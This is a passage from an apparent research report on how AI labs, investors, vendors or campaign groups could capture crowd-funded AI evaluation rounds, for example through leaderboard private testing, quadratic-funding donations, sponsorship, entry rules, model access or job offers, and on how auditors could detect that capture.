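Several of the operators worked on the Huang and Nasr paper, which describes the existing defences, including limits on how fast a person can vote, bot protection and a search for suspicious users. The operators were also adding logins and a test to tell humans from machines. The paper concludes that these measures make an attack much more expensive. But the measures have the same gap as Gitcoin's account screening, because a lab's employees could recognise their own model's style without a classifier and vote for it from genuine accounts.

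### Testing in private and publishing the best

Labs have also gained an advantage on Chatbot Arena without manipulating the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million battles involving 243 models. It found that the site let a few large companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

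Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If a company tests 27 identical versions and each rating has a random error of about ten points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would gradually correct this error. If the versions really differ, private testing has a more lasting effect, because the company can pick whichever style of answer the site's voters like best.

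In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on the leaderboard. The model on the site was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the publicly downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from companies and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the battles and tightened their rules. Every vote may have been honest, but the voters were judging a different model from the one people could use.

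Singh, Nan and colleagues also found that the site showed the big companies' models more often, which gave those companies more of the public's questions and votes to learn from. They estimated that OpenAI had received about 20% of all the data and Google about 19%, while 83 models with openly available weights had received less than 30% between them. To test whether the data helped, they trained a small model with and without it. On a test made from similar questions, the model's win rate was 23.5% without the site's data and 49.9% when that data made up 70% of its training mix.

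The paper had its own conflict of interest, because many of its authors worked at or with Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the paper's figures and its account of their policies. They said that any company could ask for private tests, that one company's choice to submit more models did not make the system unfair to others, and that they had described pre-release testing publicly in March 2024. They also thought it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't try. But they accepted a suggestion to change how the site selects models for battles.

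Since then, the site's finances have changed more than its basic method. The academic project became a company, LMArena, which raised $100 million in 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers that September. In January 2026, it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and shortened its name to Arena. It therefore earns money from some of the businesses it ranks. It also depends on a reputation for fairness, since labs would have little reason to pay for a ranking that nobody believed.

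### Does asking the public help the public or the labs?

The Arena's volunteers give their time and questions for free, and companies use the results to improve and advertise their products. *Democratic Perspectives and Corporate Captures of Crowdsourced Evaluations* argues that this is capture even if nobody rigs a vote. Labs and researchers describe crowdsourced evaluation as democratic, but participants can usually do only what a company can easily process, such as choosing between two answers, and have no opportunity to deliberate, object or refuse. The paper says that "contribution is capture" because each person gives labour, attention and data that make the company's product more valuable.

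The paper acknowledges a dilemma in its own position. Richer participation would make crowdsourced evaluations better and more legitimate, which would attract more contributors and so benefit the companies. The paper argues that people could escape this dilemma by changing who holds power over language models.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public participation in decisions about AI, is concerned instead about gaps in what gets evaluated. Its *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* divides evaluations into tests of raw ability, tests of risk, and tests of performance in a particular setting or culture. The last kind is the least developed, because labs and academics can't know every setting, and firms that evaluate for hire measure what their clients ask them to. CIP cites activists in Taiwan who want fair summaries of policy proposals,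 and support networks in Mexico that need to know whether a model can counsel victims of domestic violence in Spanish.

CIP's response is Weval, a public platform where people can write such tests themselves. Each test includes questions and a scoring guide, and the site combines the results into leaderboards. Contributors decide what counts as a good answer across a whole test, while Arena voters judge one pair of answers at a time. Others can also inspect the contributors' method. In its post, CIP argues for this approach but reports no evidence that labs have changed a model because of it.

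The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. If a lab uses the Mexican test to fix its model, it gets free help, but the people the model was failing also benefit. The charge of capture is stronger when the company decides what the public may ask, keeps the results private, or treats a high score as public consent. It is weaker when a community chooses the question, an independent group runs the test, and everyone can see the results. However, if the questions are public, a lab can train its next model on them and raise the score without fixing the underlying problem.

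A plural funding round would give the public more control than the Arena does over which tests exist. It would do less to enable the dissent the critics want, because donors can support or ignore a project but usually can't oppose it. A reader asked Manifund whether EA Community Choice would let people pay to move money away from a project they thought harmful. The organisers had not decided but leaned against it because of the extra complexity and "potential for drama".

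## How could an AI lab or another interested party capture a crowd-funded evaluation round?

No crowd-funded round of AI evaluations is on record, so any account of the risks has to draw on the arithmetic of the funding formulas, the ways people have cheated Gitcoin's rounds, and the terms on which AI labs now deal with outside evaluators. On that basis, a lab could divert a large share of a round's money using only real donors. It could probably do more, with less risk, by influencing who pays for the round, which projects may enter, who gets access to models, or where the evaluators work next.

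### Who would want to capture a round, and why?

An interested party might have any of four aims:

- *Funding lenient tests.* A lab benefits from a test that its model will pass, and a pass may come to have legal value. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a Connecticut pilot under which companies verified by a state-approved evaluator can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases.
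- *Starving unwelcome tests.* With a fixed pool, a lab can do this without attacking a test openly, by drawing matching money to other projects.
- *Steering tests at a rival.* The tests themselves may be sound, but the public learns about one company's failures and not another's.
- *Seeing test content early.* OpenAI had this advantage with most of FrontierMath.

Labs could have all four aims, and they are also rivals. Investors have similar interests to the labs they own shares in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, and a bad test result just before a listing could be expensive. Evaluation vendors, the organisations that design and run tests, want grants and may hope for contracts from the labs later.

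A vendor's interest can be hard to separate from its honest opinion. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation focuses too much on catastrophic risks and neglects how AI works in schools, offices and public services. They may well be right, but they work for organisations in the evaluation field, and two of them run a project that tests AI in real-world use. If they helped write a round's rules, they would have a stake in the result.

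Campaign groups want evidence about the risks they campaign on, and many have large mailing lists. A group that persuaded 1,000 supporters to give $10 each could take most of a small pool without breaking any rule.

### Three hundred employees

Suppose ten projects share a $200,000 pool, and each has 100 donors who give $10 each. Each project has a QF amount of $100,000 and a raw subsidy of $99,000. The subsidies are equal, so each project gets a $20,000 match.

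Suppose an eleventh project enters the round, a test that a lab expects its model to pass, and 300 of the lab's employees give it $10 each. It has three times as many donors as any other project, so its QF amount is nine times as large, at $900,000. Subtracting the $3,000 of donations leaves a raw subsidy of $897,000. The raw subsidies of all 11 projects add up to $1,887,000, and the new project's share is 47.5%. It therefore receives about $95,000, and the subsidy for each of the other projects falls to about $10,500.

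Every donor is real and would pass any identity check. If the lab refunded the donations, it would spend $3,000 in total. The table shows what happens under other rules and how the employees could adapt.

| What the employees do | Formula | Match for the lab's favoured projects | Match for each of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $10 each to one project | QF | $95,000 | $10,500 |
| The same | QF with a 10% cap | $20,000 | $18,000 |
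| Give $2 each to five projects | QF with a 10% cap | $95,000 in total | $10,500 |
| Give $10 each to one project and nothing else | CO-QF | $0 | $20,000 |
| The same, plus $1 each to one of the other ten | CO-QF | $9,900 | $19,000 |
| The same, plus $10 each to one of the other ten | CO-QF | $38,600 | $16,100 |

The 10% cap holds the newcomer to $20,000 and passes the excess to the other ten. It mainly limits very large groups, since 106 employees would be enough to reach it. But the lab can get around the cap if it favours several projects. If each employee divides the same $10 among five of them, each project gets about $19,000, just below the cap, and the five together again take $95,000. The organisers could apply a single cap to all projects that share staff, owners or funders, but they would first have to find out about those links, and an honest group with five good proposals would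 lose money.

The CO-QF rows are based on the assumption that the original projects share 500 donors, each of whom gives $10 to two projects, with the pairings spread evenly. Employees who support only their own project earn it nothing, but if they spread an extra $300 evenly over the other ten projects, they earn it about $9,900. An extra $3,000 earns it $38,600, or $20,000 with the 10% cap. These figures use the published formula, and Gitcoin's later upgrade might give different ones.

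CO-QF also allows donors to be grouped by employer. The lab's project would then get no match, no matter which other projects the lab's employees gave to. But even reliable records of where people work would not reveal an employee's spouse or a former employee who still held shares in the lab.

The example also shows the limits of using donations to defund a test. Under plain QF, an unwelcome test among the original ten loses nearly half its match. To cut the match by nine-tenths, to $2,000, the lab would need about 945 employees. With a 10% cap on a single rival project, no number of employees could reduce the match below $18,000.

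This would change if donors could give money *against* a project. Buterin and colleagues suggest that such negative contributions could reflect the harm some projects do. They also call them a "quite powerful" deterrent to collusion, since any donor could help defund a suspicious project, but warn that it is dangerous to let people defund what they dislike. Their formula subtracts the square root of each negative contribution from the sum before squaring the result. One hundred employees who each gave $10 against an unwelcome test would exactly cancel its 100 supporters, for $1,000. A round meant to pay for unwelcome tests should probably not allow negative contributions.

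### Sponsoring the matching pool

A lab could also provide some or all of the $200,000 pool. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that top AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower figure is 50 times the pool in the example.

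Under QF, a sponsor may choose a round's theme, dates and organisers, although it doesn't choose the winners. It also decides whether to pay for another round, so organisers who hope for one have a reason to avoid embarrassing the sponsor, even if it never asks them for anything.

One remedy is to put the money beyond the sponsor's control. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, and the trust holds the members' contracts. Meta cannot take the money back, but the Board still depends on the company for further payments. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review its research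 independently of the sponsors.

The organisers could require sponsors to pay for several rounds in advance, limit each to a quarter of the pool, and give them no say over staff or entries. These rules would make money harder to raise. The organisers would need at least four sponsors, and a foundation willing to give the whole $200,000 could give only $50,000, so others would have to supply the rest. Banning labs' money would be simpler, but then the companies whose products create the need for testing would not have to pay for it.

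### Writing the eligibility rules

An entry rule that excludes an unwelcome test can do more damage than the 300 employees who donate in the example. Their donations cut the test's match from $20,000 to $10,500, but the rule cuts it to zero. The teams behind the other nine projects have little reason to complain, because each project gains about $2,200.

An eligibility rule can exclude a test without mentioning it or looking unfair. Organisers might accept only tests of catastrophic risks, only applicants with a record of working with labs, or only projects that already have a developer's permission. Each of these rules has a respectable justification. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have limited government action to imminent risks of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill was not about research funding, but a funding round with a similar threshold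 for entries would exclude a test of whether chatbots give nurses the wrong drug doses, unless the applicants could predict harm on that scale.

Labs may also influence the standards that organisers borrow. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed creating a standards body for the industry. A volunteer team with no expertise in testing might reasonably adopt that body's criteria, and the labs would then have shaped the round without contacting anyone involved.

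An interested party could also capture a round through the choice of formula. Miller and colleagues explain that Gitcoin's round managers could blend QF and CO-QF, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the weight on either one. In the example, QF gives the lab's project $95,000 and CO-QF gives it nothing, so the blends would give it about $24,000, $48,000 or $71,000. Anyone who could choose among them after seeing the donations would in effect choose how much the lab's project received.

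The organisers could publish the entry criteria, formula and cap before applications open, give written reasons for every rejection, and let applicants appeal to someone the sponsors did not appoint. For a larger, compulsory fund, Kalkar and colleagues propose letting companies and evaluators give technical advice on what to ask for, but not vote on awards. These measures take time from people who are often volunteers. Published criteria are also easier to game, and organisers who have fixed the formula cannot change it when they discover an attack. For tests involving biological weapons, organisers might need to keep the reasons for a rejection private.

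### Granting or refusing access to a model

A lab can decline to cooperate with whichever projects the crowd funds. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models also risk losing their access or facing legal threats. A lab could also influence donations by announcing before the round that it would give one applicant access to an unreleased model. Sensible donors would then prefer that applicant's project, because it would be more likely to succeed.

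A lab can attach conditions on publication to the access it gives evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since an evaluator working inside one lab could carry that lab's methods to another, but it is hard to separate from self-interest. Another person told Reuters that what a lab considers secret can overlap with what the public needs to judge a model's risk.

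*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review starts, so that the developer can't restrict them when a concerning result appears. A funding round could go further and require any lab that offers access to one grantee to offer the same access to all of them, on terms published before donations open. Some labs would then offer no access. Labs that agreed would need to check every grantee's security, and a project with a $20,000 match might not be able to pay for that check.

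A round also cannot compel a lab to give evaluators access. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator whose decisions on access are legally binding, which would require legislation. They also propose that evaluators who cannot get the necessary information may report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, which would be easier to adopt. If the round paid grantees for such a report, a lab could not block a test unnoticed by ignoring emails. Donors would still not get the test they paid for, only an explanation of why it did not happen.

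A lab's control over access gives it less influence over work that doesn't need its permission, such as tests of models anyone can download, and over organisations that can manage without that access. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research organisation Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but no threat to Redwood's existence. A vendor that relies on such relationships is easier to influence.

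When an evaluator tests a model on the lab's own computers, the lab may be able to read and keep the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has focused on protecting developers' secrets and often overlooked evaluators' need for privacy. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, describes keeping some tasks private as a holdout set. A round could require grantees to do the same. They would have to write more questions, and outsiders couldn't inspect the hidden ones for mistakes or leniency, so the organisers would need an independent reviewer to do so.

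### Hiring or paying the grantees

A lab that cannot affect who wins a grant may still influence the winner. It could offer a consulting contract or a job, or just hint that one might be available. The evaluator might then choose an easier test, describe a failure more gently, or delay publishing. Koivula and Tlaie name repeat contracts, shares and later employment at a lab as threats to independence, even where nobody commits fraud. They compare the danger to what happened at Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

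*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of interests, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling those companies other services. It also recommends that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company under review and that others on the team at least disclose theirs. Kalkar and colleagues favour a stricter rule that excludes anyone who holds such shares or has an immediate family member who does. They also say that evaluators' pay should not depend on a favourable result or rise with the number of failures they find. The rule against paying more for failures matters because campaign groups and rivals may want evaluators to find as much wrong as possible.

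The shares rule would exclude many people. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie add that former staff often cannot sell theirs for some time. Waiting periods suit large audits better than small grants. Banning grantees for a year from working for any lab they had tested could easily cost them more than a $20,000 match, which might deter good applicants. For small grants, the organisers could require grantees to declare shares, contracts and job offers, update the declaration until they publish, and return unspent money if they join the lab. Those rules would not cover an offer made a month after publication.

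### Conflict rules for donors and organisers

Auditing offers well-developed precedents for the rules on grantees but not for rules on donors, because ordinary audits aren't crowd-funded. The obvious donor rule is to refuse to match donations from people who work for a company whose model the project would test. This would prevent the 300 employees from attracting any matching funds if they declared their employer honestly.

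But excluding lab employees from the match could do as much harm as the attack. Suppose one of the ten original projects has 30 sincere lab employees among its 100 donors. If the organisers exclude those 30, the project's raw subsidy falls from $99,000 to $48,300, because pairs of donors that include an employee no longer count. Its match falls from $20,000 to about $10,300, slightly less than the attack by 300 employees would have left it. Counting the 30 as a single donor who gave $300 would leave it with $11,800. Either rule would also give less weight to people who may know better than anyone which of their company's safeguards are weak.

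Under a more proportionate rule, donors would be asked to declare their employer and any shares in AI companies. The organisers would publish the totals for each project and limit the match only when one company's staff made up more than a set share of the project's donors. If that share were a third, the project with 30 employees would keep its full match and the lab's project would not. Donors would have less privacy, however, and an employee who wanted to fund a test that might embarrass their employer could be afraid to say where they worked, even if the organisers published only totals.

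People who run the round need stricter rules than donors because each of them has more influence. They should declare their interests and take no part in decisions about organisations they work for, own shares in or hope to join. The firm that screens donors should follow the same rules. The organisers could also require grantees to run each test on several leading models that the grantees did not choose, to keep tests from targeting a single rival. Testing five models costs more than testing one, and the tests may have to be shallower.

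Disclosure is easy but weak on its own. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators signal any potential conflicts of interest when they report results. That helps readers judge published tests, but it doesn't address tests that were never funded.

### The small world of AI testing

Capture is easier when the people involved already know each other. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with labs' staff and contractors. They warn that shared friendships and ways of thinking could produce a "monoculture" in which evaluators fail to question the same assumptions. A lab would not have to tell donors what to fund if they already trusted its staff and shared their views about which risks matter.

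METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how close the ties between evaluators and labs can be. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face is married to a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, and Curi gives no evidence that these ties affected its work. People in the industry told her that the field had always been small and that former lab staff were well suited to evaluating models.

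The same closeness makes honest donors look like colluders. If 40 researchers who had studied and worked together all gave to the same three projects, their records would resemble those of a cartel, and CO-QF would discount their donations even though their motives might be excellent. The public may not assume good motives either, because few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026).

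### Would a lab bother?

Labs can already pay for outside tests openly. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessors where they consider it appropriate, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. A lab that wanted a friendly test could commission one for $98,000, the amount the eleventh project received in matching money and donations. Capturing the round instead would save the lab $95,000, which would hardly justify the risk of a scandal.

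Paying for the test directly would not have the same effect, because it would add one test without taking anything from the other ten. The test would also carry the lab's name, and readers would discount it. A grant from a crowd-funded round would make the same test look like the public's choice. If labs select most of their other evaluators, a round they don't control may also be one of the few sources of tests they would rather avoid, which gives them more reason to influence it.

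Vendors have a simpler motive, which is money. A small evaluation company could use $95,000 to pay for a member of staff, and it has no large budget to use instead. Most of the cheating Gitcoin has described was by people who wanted matching money or free tokens, and few of them seem to have cared what the round achieved. Organizers of an evaluation round should probably expect more trouble from applicants than from the labs those applicants test.

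The risk of exposure would deter a lab from instructing hundreds of employees to donate. If each of the 300 employees independently had a 1% chance of telling a journalist, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. But a manager could give no instruction and just post a link to the project with a brief endorsement. Staff who worried about AI safety might then donate because they thought, in some cases rightly, that it was a good test. The money would move exactly as in the example, but whether this counts as capture is debatable, since the employees believe in the project and nobody has paid them.

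Methods of capture that don't need donors involve far fewer people. Two or three people can decide not to renew a sponsorship, write a narrow entry rule, refuse a request for access or make a job offer. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, and often that explanation will be true.

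## How could capture be detected?

Donation records can help an auditor find donors who acted together, though any method of detecting them will also flag innocent people. The records don't show a sponsor's influence, a narrow entry rule or a refusal of access. To find those, the auditor would have to examine the evaluations rejected from the round and the results of the funded ones.

### Similar donations at similar times

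People who follow the same instructions tend to give similar amounts to the same projects at about the same time. Bernardineli, Zargham and Emmett (2022), in *Colluding Communities or New Markets?*, looked for distinctive patterns of giving in GR8. They mapped the round as a network linking donors to the projects they supported, and used an algorithm to divide it into five communities. Two of the communities they examined had many ties to other projects, but the one around a project called DAppChaser, with 966 donors and 85 projects, had few. Many of its donors had given to a single project and little else.

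That could have been collusion, or it could have been a new community, in this case in China, using Gitcoin for the first time. Gitcoin had created a separate pool for East Asian projects to attract such users. The team behind the identity system BrightID had noticed the pattern and was helping to check whether each donor was a different person. Bernardineli and colleagues concluded that an algorithm could flag the cluster but might not be able to determine which explanation was correct.

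Auditors can easily overrate coincidences in timing. In the Fileverse dispute, Gitcoin treated a founder's donation, made 32 minutes before one from a suspected sybil, as evidence of a link. The founders replied that the suspect account had donated almost every day for four weeks. If an account gives once a day at a random time, there is about a 4% chance that a given donation from someone else will fall within 32 minutes of one from that account. With three such accounts the chance is about 13%, and it is higher at the start of a round, when many people donate. An auditor who finds that 200 lab employees gave within an hour of each other has much better evidence, but should still check whether a newsletter or podcast had mentioned the project that morning.

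*Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that records of this kind can never distinguish real people who collude from real people who work together, because both groups have genuine identities and links, and the colluders fake only the value of their work. As evidence, the post reports that a model given only the network of links scored about 0.53 at predicting human jurors' judgements of software projects, where guessing scores 0.50, and about 0.60 when data on popularity and funding were added. This support is indirect, because the jurors were judging value, not collusion. The post accepts that a ring whose members endorse each other in a circle leaves a recognisable pattern. But its main conclusion, that an auditor needs some evidence from outside the suspected group, is hard to avoid when the donors are 300 real employees.

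### Money that returns to the donors

A payment from a project or a lab to the donors is better evidence than similarity, because honest donors rarely get their money back. On a public blockchain, an auditor can trace where a donor's money came from and where the project's money went, as the anonymous accuser in GG23 claimed to have done.

Outsiders often can't trace funds past an exchange because they can't see which customer owns which funds. The Fileverse founders traced their suspected attackers to two exchanges. They proposed that Gitcoin ask the exchanges to confirm only that the accounts did not belong to the founders, without naming a customer. Confirmation would have shown that the founders did not own the accounts, but it would not have ruled out a friend acting for them.

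A lab could refund its staff's donations through payroll or an expense claim, and the refunds would not appear on the blockchain. An auditor would then need a report from somebody inside the scheme. Jiajia, Bernardineli and Emmett (2022) point out in *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* that a single report can expose a whole group. They count about 35 reports to Gitcoin in GR8 but don't say how many proved correct. A round for AI evaluations would need a confidential way for employees to send in a message or a receipt.

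### Declared employers and funders

If the organisers ask donors where they work, the auditor can compare the mix of employers among each project's donors with the mix across the whole round. Suppose 5% of all donors work for one lab. A project with 100 donors should have about five from that lab, and 30 would need explaining. The explanation may be innocent, since the project might test a safeguard that those employees work on.

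Organisers will learn more by asking people for facts (employer, shares, any refund of the donation) than by asking whether they have a conflict of interest. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 studies of meat and health. Of the 63 that disclosed meat industry funding, only 33 also declared a conflict of interest. In another 99 studies, Teimouri and colleagues could not tell whether there were industry ties.

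Grantees should declare in-kind support as well as money. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing protocols for medical trials, counts free drugs, statistical services and medical writers as financial support. The equivalents for an AI evaluation would be free use of a model, computing credits and engineers' time.

Someone who donates on instructions may also lie on the form. The form still helps the organisers, because they can withhold the match for a false declaration without proving why the person gave.

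### Recalculating the round without a group

Gitcoin calculates its fraud tax by comparing each project's match with and without suspected sybils. An auditor can make the same comparison for any group of donors, such as one company's staff, everyone who gave in the same hour, or all the wallets that one source funded.

Take the round from the previous section, in which ten projects each have 100 donors who give $10 and the pool is $200,000. This time, the eleventh project has 300 donors who give $10 each, of whom 200 work for the same lab and 100 have no known connection to it. Under plain QF with no cap, the results are:

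| | Match with all donors | Match without the 200 employees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eleventh project | $95,100 | $18,200 | −$76,900 |
| Each of the other ten | $10,500 | $18,200 | +$7,700 |

The employees therefore moved about $76,900, or 38% of the pool. With a 10% cap on each project, they would have moved about $1,800, because the cap would already have held the eleventh project to $20,000.

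The calculation measures how much a group affected the result, not whether it did anything wrong. Removing any other 200 of the project's 300 donors would give the same figures, since the formula treats them alike, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the 200 acted together. If the auditor removes the donors from each of 40 employers in turn and reports only the largest change, some company will look influential in every funding round.

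The size of a group is also a poor guide to its effect. According to *Gitcoin Grants Round 9* (2021), over 15% of the round's contributions were probably fraudulent, but the fraud tax was less than half that percentage of the pool. For GR10, Bernardineli removed 1,270 of 14,203 donors (9%), which reallocated only about 2% of the pool.

### The optimality gap

BlockScience, which built Gitcoin's early detection model, tried to avoid having to choose a suspicious group in advance. Its researchers reasoned that colluders want as much matching money as possible for each dollar they donate, so an auditor could look for groups with suspiciously high ratios of matching money to donations. Jiajia and colleagues describe the method in an article on Gitcoin's blog that is dated 2022 but was written around GR8, in late 2020.

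The *optimality gap* is the most extra matching money a group of donors could have attracted by rearranging its gifts. Suppose ten donors have $10 each and can choose between two projects. If five give to each project, the two raw subsidies total $400. If all ten back the same project, the raw subsidy is $900, the most they can get. The divided group therefore has a gap of $500, and the united group has a gap of zero. The researchers expected most communities to fall in the middle and colluders to have unusually small gaps.

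The example also shows that ten strangers who all love one project and give to nothing else have a gap of zero, the same as ten conspirators. The researchers intended the measure only to select projects for human review, but it would have selected many honest ones with loyal supporters.

The optimality gap never got a full test. The team inserted an invented attack, with three donors and nine projects, into Gitcoin's data and invited other people to design more. Bernardineli (2021) reports in *2nd research iteration results & roadmapping* that by December 2021 the researchers had working software, but it could calculate the gap only in limited circumstances. The computing time for one QF result grew with the square of the problem's size, and a large study might have needed tens of thousands of results. Bernardineli wrote that further testing was blocked until somebody found a faster method.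 Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* records that Gitcoin replaced BlockScience's separate sybil-detection model in that round. There appears to be no public record of anyone using the optimality gap since.

### Why most of the flagged donors may be innocent

Even a test that sounds accurate can flag mostly honest donors, because they greatly outnumber directed ones. Suppose 1,000 people donate and an interested party has directed 50 of them. A test that flags 80% of the directed donors and 10% of the honest ones would flag 40 directed donors and 95 honest ones, so only about 30% of the donors it flagged would be directed. For at least half of them to be directed, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 4% of the honest donors.

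A second test can reduce the number of innocent donors flagged. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, applying it to the 135 flagged donors would leave about 32 directed donors and nine or ten innocent ones. However, the two tests together would miss 18 of the 50 directed donors. Tests are also seldom independent. For example, if a newsletter brings in 30 honest newcomers, their gifts will be similar in both timing and choice of project, so a test of either would flag them.

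The flags are better evidence about a project than about any one donor. If all 50 directed donors gave to a project that also had 50 honest ones, the test would flag about 45 of its 100 supporters, compared with about ten for an honest project of the same size. The organisers would have good reason to investigate, although they still couldn't tell which of the 45 had followed instructions. A high number of flags can also mislead, because a test may wrongly flag nearly all the supporters a project recruits who are new to the platform, as happened to the Romanian climate project WarmOFF.

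In a real round nobody knows the test's error rates in advance, but organisers can estimate them by having people judge a random sample of donors. The sample has to include donors whom the test did not flag, or organisers will learn nothing about the ones it missed. Gitcoin did this and found that it had flagged far more accounts in GR14 than its reviewers would have.

Directed donors are rare among the people the test doesn't flag, so reviewers need a large sample to estimate how many it missed. In the example, ten of the 865 unflagged people are directed. If reviewers examined 200 of the 865, they should find about two, but they would have a 7% chance of finding none. Finding two would be consistent with anything from two to nearly 30 missed donors in the whole round.

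Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged 5% of honest donors to be directed, a round in which 5% of donors really were directed would appear to have nearly 10%. Teimouri and colleagues had two people independently screen a tenth of the articles considered for their review, and the pairs agreed on 84–86% of decisions. Judging whether an article belongs in a review is much easier than judging why somebody gave $10. Organisers should therefore have two people judge each donor in the sample without seeing the test's result, and publish how often the two disagree.

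### What donor records cannot show

None of these methods would detect an entry rule that excluded, for example, a test of chatbots' advice on drug doses. Nobody could have donated to that test, so there would be no donors to remove and no match to recalculate. The methods would also miss a lab's refusal to give access to its model after the money has gone out, because the donation records would be the same as if the lab had agreed.

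The auditor would need other documents: the sponsors' contracts, dated drafts of the entry rules, every application, and every access request with the lab's answer. Organisers can easily keep these from the first day but would struggle to reconstruct them a year later. Some influence would still leave no record, such as a sponsor's remark over lunch or a job offer that the grantee doesn't declare.

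Another approach is to judge the round by its results. In the discussion after GR14, the head of Gitcoin's fraud team described a choice between policing who takes part and measuring how well the round had allocated its money, but he did not know which was right. Gitcoin had no agreed measure of a good allocation. An auditor looking for capture has the narrower task of checking whether the results favour whoever had influence over the round.

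### Do the funded tests favour the sponsor?

Medical researchers have asked for decades how to detect capture by drug companies. The main review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), combines 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

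A risk ratio of 1.27 in the table below means industry-sponsored studies had the outcome 1.27 times as often as the others. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
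| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | None given |

The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding (concealing who received which treatment). An auditor who inspected only each study's procedures would have missed the pattern, which appeared when the researchers compared many studies with different funders. An auditor could miss leniency in an AI evaluation for the same reason, since the evaluation might follow its own protocol perfectly.

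The comparison cannot show what caused the difference. A company may slant a trial, but it may also prefer to pay for trials of products it has good reason to think will work. Cochrane's reviewers believe there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not explain.

Teimouri and colleagues found a much larger difference in research on meat, where 75% of industry-funded studies reached conclusions favourable to meat, compared with 10% of independently funded ones. The reviewers classified each conclusion before they knew about the study's industry ties, so their suspicions could not have produced the gap. The industry may have chosen researchers who already agreed with it, or questions whose answers would favour meat. Either would also be a form of capture in a funding round.

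Joint funding may weaken the tendency of trial results to favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 funded by industry and others (80%). But the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, and 80% is still high.

The pattern is not universal. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal experiments on a class of heart drugs and found larger effects in the studies without industry funding. However, the conclusions favoured the drug more often in studies with industry funding (18 of 19) than in those without (21 of 28), though this difference could be due to chance. An auditor of AI evaluations should therefore compare the measured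 failure rates separately from the wording of the summaries.

Such comparisons work in medicine because most trial reports name their funders and trials of the same kind of drug are similar enough to combine. AI evaluations would need comparable records. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, recommends reporting the funders' names and their exact role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting. A description of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath would have told readers that the company could see most of the questions, which naming it as the funder would not have done. Evaluation reports should also give the model version and a pass mark set in advance, so that "favourable" has a fixed meaning.

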